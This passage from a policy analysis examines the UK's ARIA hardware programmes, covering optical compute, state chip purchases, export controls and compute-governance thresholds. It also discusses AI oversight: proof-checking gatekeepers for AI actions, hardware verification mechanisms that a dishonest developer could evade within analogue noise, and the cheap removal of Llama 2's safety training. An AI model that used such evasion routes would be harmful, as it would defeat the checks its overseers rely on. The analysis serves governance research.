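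Oriole Networks, a spin-out from University College London, supplies the network for the third cluster. An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads where the data should go, and turns the signals back into light. An optical circuit switch redirects the light itself, which avoids both conversions, but no data can pass while the switch changes its connections. Switches with moving mirrors take milliseconds to do this. A link that carries 400 gigabits per second could have sent 500 megabytes during a pause of 10 milliseconds, but only 500 bytes during a pause of 10 nanoseconds. Oriole aims for nanosecond switching, which would let the network change its connections between one short message and the next.

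### Lumai's optical servers

The fourth cluster uses light to do arithmetic. ARIA had left optical computing out of its 2024 portfolio, but in November 2026 it announced that the Lab would install servers from Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out. By then Lumai had a product to test, and ARIA's chief science and technology officer, David Lewis, called it the most mature optical platform the agency had evaluated.

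Lumai's servers represent numbers by the brightness of light beams and multiply them using lenses and other passive parts. They are designed for prefill, the stage when a model processes the user's prompt. Ordinary silicon chips then handle decode, when the model generates its answer token by token.

In its release, published in Photonics Online as *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, Lumai claims 90% less power use in data centres, a tenth of the total cost of owning GPUs, and at least 16 times the energy efficiency per inference when its servers work alongside silicon. These figures are not measurements from the Lab.

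**The 16-fold figure can't hold for all workloads.** Even if Lumai's servers used no energy and decode stayed the same, the whole job would become 16 times more efficient only if prefill had used at least 15/16, or about 94%, of the energy. That could be true when a model reads a long report and replies with one line, but it is unlikely for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. The Lab could show which workloads the figure holds for by publishing results for several ratios of prompt length to answer length.

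There is little evidence so far for any of the clusters. According to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), the Lab is "already running real workloads on British hardware". This means at least some of the equipment works, but doesn't show whether that equipment is cheaper than a commercial system.

### From research grant to state purchase

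The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, is meant to take British hardware from the laboratory to the market. It combines more than £1.1bn of public and private investment in research, training, purchasing and finance for companies. About two-thirds, £750m, is for one supercomputer that will mix different kinds of chip. Researchers will use it as part of the AI Research Resource, the UK's public computing network for AI. Hazell reports that it should start operating in 2030.

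The plan sets aside £400m of the £750m for specialised chips. The first £150m is an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product before it is fully ready. This is meant to give start-ups a first buyer, because customers often won't buy a chip that nobody has used. Unlike a grant, which helps a company build a prototype, an order gives it a customer and some revenue to show investors.

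In the plan it published under Keir Starmer, the UK government promised to award the £150m in the summer, but the contracts came on 6 December. They are worth £146.8m and go to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Ministers under Starmer's successor announced them, so the policy has at least survived a change of prime minister.

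Of the three companies, only Fractile was among the 12 projects that ARIA chose in 2024. ARIA's £5m is small beside the rest of Fractile's capital:

| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ARIA research award | £5m |
| May 2026 | Series B funding round | £165m |
| November 2026 | Series C funding round, including the UK state | More than £500m |
| December 2026 | State purchase contracts, shared with OLIX and Lumai | £146.8m |

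The award is less than 1% of the money in the first three rows. It arrived early, when £5m matters much more to a start-up, and ARIA's approval may have helped convince investors. But a company with a promising inference chip was likely to interest investors anyway, so it is hard to credit ARIA with much of what followed.

The Lab hasn't had much influence on the purchases either. Lumai won its contract about five weeks after it announced its deployment at the Lab, and neither Fractile nor OLIX is a partner in any of the four clusters. Officials may have seen private test results. In the government's pipeline, companies demonstrate their hardware before they deploy it, but the state bought this hardware before the Lab had published a comparison.

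The Lab could matter more for the next round of purchases, since another £250m of the chip budget remains. The plan gave the Lab at least £20m on top of ARIA's £50m, and ministers raised the £20m to £25m on 8 December. The Lab also works with a £100m research procurement scheme run by Sovereign AI, the government's fund for AI companies. Also on 8 December, ministers put £9.8m into a supercomputer at Durham University where British companies can demonstrate hardware to customers and investors. Its purpose seems very similar to the Lab's, and start-ups with few engineers may not have time to install their chips in both.

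### Who would control the machines, the designs and the factories?

The UK can own AI hardware without inventing it. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, already has 5,400 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. A foreign government can't easily switch it off, but can stop the sale of spare parts and replacements (see the next section on export controls). If Scaling Compute made hardware a thousand times cheaper, the UK could buy more computing with the same budget. For a task of fixed size, such as running a model for the health service, cheaper hardware would give the country more control. It would help less in a race to train the best model, because richer competitors could also buy more.

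Lower energy use may benefit the UK more than its competitors. Hazell lists structurally higher energy costs among the UK's weaknesses, and Gavin Ferris, CommonAI's chief executive, argues that the country has to build its computing within the limits of its available power.

The programme has its best claim to increasing British control in chip designs, but ARIA's rules limit how much of that control lasts. ARIA's *Live seed funding, plants and robots* says that the agency keeps no intellectual property rights in the work it funds, takes no equity in spin-outs, and funds the best people "whoever and wherever they are". These rules are sensible for attracting good researchers quickly, but they also meant that ARIA had no shares to vote when Qualcomm agreed to buy Alphawave Semi, and that part of the money went to American companies such as Normal Computing and Rain AI. Arm, which the government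 presents as the model for British chip design, has belonged mostly to the Japanese group SoftBank since 2016.

The state has started to buy shares by other means. Its Sovereign AI fund has invested in OLIX, and in November it joined the British Business Bank in Fractile's Series C round. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) says the round was worth more than £500m and valued Fractile at more than £5bn. The investors in the round therefore bought roughly a tenth of the company between them, and the state bought only part of that. The other investors include Lightspeed, Redpoint and CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Alphabet. Alphabet also owns Google, which competes with Fractile by designing its own AI chips.

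A small state shareholding is unlikely to stop a sale. Ministers have a stronger tool in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block or undo takeovers whether or not the state owns shares. In 2022 they used it to make the Chinese-owned company Nexperia sell most of a chip factory in Newport, Wales. But the Act can't ensure that the buyer is British, and Vishay, an American company, eventually bought the factory.

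Chip factories are the weakest point, and the government and its advisers are trying to make the UK's dependence on overseas factories safer rather than end it. In its plan, the government acknowledges that leading-edge fabrication is "concentrated globally" and difficult for small companies to use, and it offers them help to reach factories overseas. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the prime minister, recommended that ministers seek access to leading-edge technology directly from companies and in trade negotiations.

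Scaling Compute's original target could give the UK more control, because ARIA wanted hardware that does not rely mainly on leading-edge fabrication. Factories in Taiwan, South Korea, Germany and China can all make 28-nanometre chips, so a British designer that needed only this older process would be much harder to cut off from supply. However, the Lab's tests don't exclude hardware that relies on leading-edge fabrication. Its first cluster uses existing GPUs, and even Lumai's optical servers need silicon chips alongside them to generate the answers.

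### Is leverage enough?

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told London Tech Week that sovereignty means a country having enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter. The government doesn't claim that the UK can make everything itself, but if foreign companies depend on a British part, their governments have a reason not to cut the UK off. Ministers also argue that too much of the money from British inventions has been made abroad.

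CEPA, a Washington think tank, agrees that the UK was right not to build its own leading-edge factory, which it calls an extraordinarily expensive and risky gamble for a mid-sized economy. It also calls the plan's promise to buy from start-ups interesting. It was harsher about the previous semiconductor strategy, which it said recycled existing funds and had no convincing way to turn research into commercial success. State orders are a reasonable answer to that criticism, but leverage also requires foreign buyers, because a chip that only the British government buys gives nobody abroad a reason to keep the UK supplied.

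Foreign buyers have plenty of other suppliers that have far more money. Alphabet alone spent about $91bn on buildings and equipment in 2025, enough to pay for the entire £1.1bn plan every six days. AMD, an American chip company that supports the Lab and is working with Oriole to test its network, has promised to invest up to £2bn in the UK over five years, more than the plan itself. Hazell repeats a common argument that the UK can't outspend such companies but can choose its strategy better. This is possible, since one good component can matter to a very large industry. But AMD and the other large chip companies can buy the start-up that makes it, as Qualcomm did with Alphawave.

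## Would cheaper hardware make frontier AI harder to govern?

If factories in many countries could make good AI chips, the UK could more easily secure a supply, but so could everyone else. This matters for compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, limiting or allocating computing power. Cheaper hardware would probably weaken compute governance, mainly because more people could train or run a powerful model. The size of the effect depends on whether the hardware also uses less energy and whether it can train models or only run them.

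### Why governments try to control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Compute is detectable because large AI data centres use a lot of power. It is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. The supply chain is concentrated too. Most of the best AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

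President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations to train a model, and California uses the same threshold now. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting this much compute would cost at least $100m, but their inputs, an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed for about $5.60 an hour, give about $520m. The $100m figure fits GPT-4, which they estimated took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. At Runpod's more recent price of $1.99 an hour, the 94 million GPU-hours needed to reach the threshold would cost about $190m.

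A developer would need about 39,000 H100s to finish the training run in 100 days, and the chips alone would draw 27 megawatts. Hardware that was a thousand times cheaper but used the same power would be almost as easy to detect. If its energy use also fell a thousandfold, the chips would draw 27 kilowatts, about as much as nine electric kettles, and could run in a basement. Scaling Compute can't make AI cheap without most of that energy saving, so if it fully succeeded, large training runs would become hard to detect.

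Owners could still keep other people away from their chips, but there would be many more owners. About 76 machines that met ARIA's target, costing £335,000 in total, could do the 10^26 run in 100 days. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They accept that, under this policy, many risky capabilities would come within reach of "ungovernable" compute as hardware and software improve.

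The programme conflicts with compute governance most directly over the concentrated supply chain. Bramhavar lists diversifying that supply chain as one of the programme's overarching goals. Sastry and colleagues doubted that new kinds of chip would change much. They thought that brain-inspired chips were mainly useful for inference and would still need the silicon supply chain, and that optical computing was mostly speculative. Optical computing is less speculative now that the UK government is buying Lumai's optical servers. Brain-inspired chips still need silicon, but that is less reassuring if the silicon can come from a 28-nanometre factory in China.

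### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Cheaper hardware would let more developers reach these thresholds, because the same training run would cost less but take the same number of operations. At the Runpod price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $19m, and at a thousandth of that price it would cost $19,000. Regulators would then have to supervise university groups and tiny start-ups, or raise the threshold and stop checking models that they now consider risky. The EU law requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary, and lists better hardware efficiency as one reason to do so.

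A threshold based on cost has the opposite problem. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly covered models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100m. If hardware became a thousand times cheaper, a 10^26 run would cost $190,000 and fall outside the bill, although the model would be just as capable. SB 53 has no cost test, but it reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. A ten-person company below that revenue with a 10^26 model would have only lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

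With analogue hardware, it is also unclear what counts as an operation. Suppose Normal Computing's method is used to invert a matrix with 1,000 rows. A regulator could count zero floating-point operations, because the oscillators perform none. It could count about a billion, the number a digital chip would need to do the same job. Or it could count the multiplications needed to average 10 million readings of the noise, which would be about 10 trillion.

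For most models there is a simple solution, which is to count the arithmetic in the model and ignore the hardware. The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute as

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, close to OpenAI's figure. It would work equally well for a grid of resistors that carried out ordinary training, but not for equilibrium propagation, because the circuit settles into an answer instead of taking a fixed number of steps.

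US export controls depend on a chip's technical specifications. Under rules from October 2023, the Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the main controls start at 4,800. The rules mention in-memory processors, so analogue chips aren't exempt, but they compute with electric currents, which have no obvious number of bits. If officials treated a resistor grid as 4-bit instead of 8-bit, its score would halve. A second test divides the score by the chip's area, to catch small chips that buyers could combine. It counts only silicon with newer, three-dimensional transistors, so it doesn't appear to cover 28-nanometre chips.

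The Scaling Inference Lab could also weaken export controls without inventing a chip. If it publishes a good way to run models on cheap or older GPUs, buyers who can't get the newest chips can use it too.

### Who gains from cheaper compute?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of making training cheaper. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets better performance for the same money. They write performance p as

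p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested, f_h is the amount of compute it buys, and f_a is the performance that the compute produces. Scaling Compute mainly tries to improve f_h.

Suppose one developer has £100m and another has £100,000. If hardware becomes a thousand times cheaper, the smaller developer can buy as much compute as the larger one could before. But the larger developer can now buy what would once have cost £100bn, so it still has a thousand times more. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the richest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments a small group to supervise. Those developers can also use their stronger models to build defences before others catch up.

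This is reassuring only if others take long enough to catch up. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. If both rates applied to today's models, a capability that costs £100m now would cost £100,000 in about five and a half years. A thousandfold improvement in hardware would remove that delay if it arrived all at once, but it would arrive more slowly as factories increased production, and the largest companies would probably buy most of the early supply.

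Larger developers' lead also matters less in some fields. Once a model is good enough for a task, further improvement adds little and smaller developers catch up. In biology, attackers may have a lasting advantage, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

The programme's turn towards inference changes both effects. Hardware that only runs models can't train new ones, so access depends on which models developers release or thieves steal. Anyone who downloads a model can run more copies of it, or let it reason for longer, without coming near a training threshold. The richest developers can do the same on a larger scale, and can also use the cheap inference for training, because reasoning models learn largely by generating many attempts at a problem and reinforcing the good ones.

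Inference-only chips have one advantage for governments, because developers would still need GPUs for pre-training and governments already know how to track GPUs. That advantage would disappear if Cornell's project in the programme succeeds in training models on hardware designed for inference.

### Does the programme speed up dangerous AI?

People who worry about AI risk often object to anything that makes AI progress faster. Applied to Scaling Compute, the argument has three premises:

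1. The programme makes AI hardware improve faster.
2. Cheaper hardware brings dangerous capabilities sooner, or to more people.
3. Safety work doesn't speed up enough to compensate.

Critics make this argument about AI hardware in general, and don't seem to have published a version that names Scaling Compute. The most extreme version is Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), which proposes what its title describes.

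Scaling Compute most plausibly has a small chance of making a large difference, which is enough to take seriously the objection that ARIA speeds up hardware. ARIA's budget is tiny beside those of the large technology companies, new kinds of chip take years to reach the market, and some of the funded companies may never get there. But ARIA can't use these points to dismiss the objection, because it says its programmes should pursue things that are "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", a phrase Bramhavar's thesis repeats. Either Scaling Compute meets that standard and does speed up hardware, or much of its money is wasted.

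Open-weight models already give more people access to dangerous capabilities without new hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Someone who can download a dangerous model doesn't need to train one, so cheaper training adds less risk than it seems to. Cheaper inference may add more, especially for tasks where running more copies of a model helps. For example, an attacker who can afford a thousand times as many AI agents can search far more software for weaknesses, though defenders can run more agents too.

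There is good evidence that safety work is falling behind. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than our ability to manage their risks. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say it may be impossible to reconcile the AI race with safety.

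The best reply is that cheaper hardware would help safety researchers too. Nvidia has promised $250m of computing over five years for AI safety research in the UK, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK*. At the Runpod price, that $50m a year would keep about 2,900 H100s running continuously. If hardware were a thousand times cheaper, a $50,000 grant would buy the same year of computing. Companies could also afford to have a second model check everything the first one does, which now adds a lot to running costs.

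However, people working to make AI more capable would get the same discount, and there are many more of them. Cheap hardware helps safety on balance only if a shortage of compute holds back safety research more than it holds back other AI research. This may be true in universities, but it seems less likely at the largest AI companies.

### Does Safeguarded AI make up for it?

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in five years and the defence against it in six, leaving people exposed for a year. If cheaper hardware brings the danger forward by two years and the defence by one, they are exposed for two years. If it brings the danger forward by one year and the defence by two, both arrive in year four. By this standard, cheaper hardware is acceptable if it brings the defence forward at least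 as much as the danger.

ARIA also funds protection through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59m according to its page on ARIA's website. In 2024 that was slightly more than the nearly £50m for Scaling Compute, but since adding the Scaling Inference Lab, ARIA has spent considerably more on hardware than on protection.

David Dalrymple originally designed Safeguarded AI around a "gatekeeper". An AI system would propose an action together with a mathematical proof that the action met a safety requirement, and a small, trusted program would check the proof before the system could act. The proof would cover only a model of the world, so it would be only as reliable as that model. Dalrymple hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind such gatekeepers.

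ARIA changed this plan as AI improved. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA therefore cancelled a planned award for developing specialised AI, since ordinary models would soon have many of the same abilities. Nora Ammann, now Programme Director with Dalrymple as an adviser, describes the new plan in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA moved the £18m for specialised AI into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists it as still taking applications for cybersecurity work.

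The new plan fits well with cheaper hardware, in some ways better than the old one. Secure software protects people whoever owns the chips, so it would still work if compute governance failed. The programme also relies on large numbers of AI agents to search for proofs. This search takes a lot of inference, while checking a finished proof takes little compute, so cheaper inference would speed up this defence. But verified software does little against a biological attack, and £59m won't secure more than a small part of the world's computer systems.

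There is little evidence that ARIA planned the two programmes together. Bramhavar's thesis doesn't discuss safety or misuse, and Ammann's doesn't mention Scaling Compute. ARIA announced the 12 hardware teams and 22 Safeguarded AI teams in the same post in October 2024 but didn't connect them. No milestone in either thesis depends on the other programme's results, so nothing in the plans would slow the hardware down if the safety work fell behind.

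### Could new chips make AI easier to govern?

The closest connection between the programmes is a proposal for AI chips that Safeguarded AI's two directors, Ammann and Dalrymple, co-wrote. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests adding a secure processor to each accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would check whether the accelerator was following agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Countries could then verify that others were keeping an agreement without seeing their models or data.

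New hardware is a good opportunity to try building in mechanisms for verifying how AI is developed, because designers can include security from the start. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that such mechanisms would have to resist attackers as capable as states, protect the hardware owners' secrets, and work across many chip designs and networks. Scaling Compute would increase the variety of designs.

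Cheap chips also leave less money for security. ARIA's 2024 estimate came to about £8,600 per GPU, so a £20 security part would barely change the cost. If a new accelerator cost £8.60, the same part would more than triple its price. Designers could avoid this by sharing one security part among a group of chips, but they would then have to protect the connections between the chips.

Analogue chips would also make some checks harder. One way to verify a training run is to repeat a small part of it and compare the results. Two digital chips can give almost identical answers, but noise makes an analogue chip give a different answer each time. An inspector would have to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within them. The Lab could repeat part of a training run on several analogue chips to find out how serious this is, and publish how much the results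 vary.
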